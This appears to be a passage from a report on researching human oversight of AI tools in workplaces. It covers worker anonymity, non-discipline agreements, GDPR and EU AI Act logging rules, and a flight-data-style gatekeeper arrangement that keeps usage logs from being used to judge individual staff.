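Leaving names off the form often doesn't hide who someone is. If a report mentions that one of the two night-shift dispatchers ignores the routing software, her colleagues could easily guess which one. The organisation should combine small teams or withhold their figures. In Utrecht, the researchers replaced patient and staff identifiers with random values as early as they could. They also removed the records of three patients who had objected to their use in research. The random values still show which entries came from the same nurse, so someone with other information might work out who she is.

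The promise not to discipline anyone needs exceptions, and staff should know them before they agree. Under Ma and Rankin's rules, even observers who step in to prevent an accident don't report names to management. They don't intervene over lesser risks. In Ma and Rankin's example, an observer sees a ramp worker in unsuitable shoes and says nothing, and the worker may be injured later. They say an organisation has to recognise this risk when it adopts the programme.

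Such silence is harder to justify when the risk falls on a client. An observer who sees a caseworker lower a child's risk score to avoid a home visit can't keep quiet about it, as she might about unsuitable shoes. The agreement could require the observer to raise the case with an independent child-protection specialist, who would make sure the child was safe without telling the caseworker's manager how the case came up. It should also state what happens if the observer suspects a crime.

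Joint sponsorship makes these promises more believable, because the union can object publicly if the employer breaks them. Ma and Rankin suggest sending a letter, signed by the most senior manager and endorsed by employee representatives, at least a month before observations begin. A union representative may accompany the first observers. Quality inspectors should not be observers, since colleagues will go on seeing them as inspectors whatever they say. Ma and Rankin warn that the programme can collapse at once if observers pass minor faults to management and somebody is punished.

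### Limits in law

Monitoring can be unlawful even if staff agree to it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer needs a legal basis for processing personal data, and employee consent is usually a poor one because European data protection authorities doubt that people can freely refuse a request from their employer. Employers normally have to rely on another basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the intrusion. They must also state their purpose, collect no more data than they need and tell staff what they are doing. They will usually need to assess the risks to staff in writing before starting systematic monitoring.

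The European Court of Human Rights set out similar tests in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). A company had read an engineer's private messages on an account he had opened at its request to answer customers. The court found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy. Among other things, they should have considered whether the company had warned him in advance, how much it had read, why it had read the messages and whether something less intrusive would have worked. By these standards, counting how often a team opens a risk score is much easier to defend than recording everyone's screen all day.

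In Germany, a works council, which represents a company's employees, has a right to a say before the employer introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. Courts have read this right broadly, so it can cover an AI tool with a usage log even if the employer has no plans to look at the log. US law generally gives employers more freedom. New York State, for example, requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring but does not require a union's agreement.

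The EU AI Act will require some of the logs that researchers want. It classes some AI systems as high-risk, including those that help decide who gets public benefits, assess people's creditworthiness or prioritise emergency calls. Providers must build these systems to record events automatically. Organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard or override its output.

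These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as benefits decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The GDPR applies in the meantime.

Even when the logging rules do apply, the logs may not contain what a researcher needs. The Act generally requires logs to record events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system operates. It doesn't specifically require a record of whether the operator opened an output, how long she looked at it or what else she consulted. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the log must also identify the people who verified the result. An organisation that wants to study oversight should therefore specify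 the extra events when it buys the tool, and justify each one under data protection law.

The Act also lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk, and employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. It already bans AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. A researcher may use an eye tracker to record where a radiologist looks, subject to the other rules, but shouldn't buy software that claims to detect her boredom.

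### Logs for learning and logs for judging

A log of a team's use of an AI tool can usually also show how one person uses it, so managers will be tempted to check on individuals, and they may have good reasons. An officer who signs police reports without reading them could help convict an innocent person, and a caseworker who changes entries may deprive another family of help. Clients could reasonably ask why an agency with evidence of this doesn't act on it.

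Patterns in logs are weak evidence against individuals. Suppose 10 of an agency's 200 caseworkers game their inputs, and a statistical rule flags 80 per cent of them and 5 per cent of everyone else. That is eight people who gamed their inputs and nine or ten who didn't, so more than half of those flagged will have done nothing wrong. The same rule could still help find a badly worded question on the form, because that doesn't depend on whether any particular caseworker is guilty.

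Using the log to judge people also makes it less useful for learning. Once caseworkers know that changing an answer after seeing the score counts against them, some will work out the right answer on paper first, and others will stop correcting genuine mistakes.

Airlines faced the same problem with flight recorders. US regulations bar the FAA from using data from an approved flight-data programme to take enforcement action against an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Airlines commonly also agree with the pilots' union that only a gatekeeper, often a union pilot, can link a flight to its crew. If analysts want to know why a crew landed too fast, the gatekeeper can phone the pilots and pass on their explanation without their names.

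An agency could adopt the same arrangement for an AI tool. Analysts would work with coded records, and a gatekeeper whom staff trusted would contact a caseworker when an entry needed explaining. Managers could still investigate misconduct through complaints, supervision or ordinary file reviews, but they couldn't search the research data for suspects. The exception for deliberate acts would need careful wording, since workarounds and input gaming are deliberate. It might cover only acts meant to harm a client or benefit the operator, so it wouldn't apply to the caseworker who changed an answer to keep a child in a good foster home.
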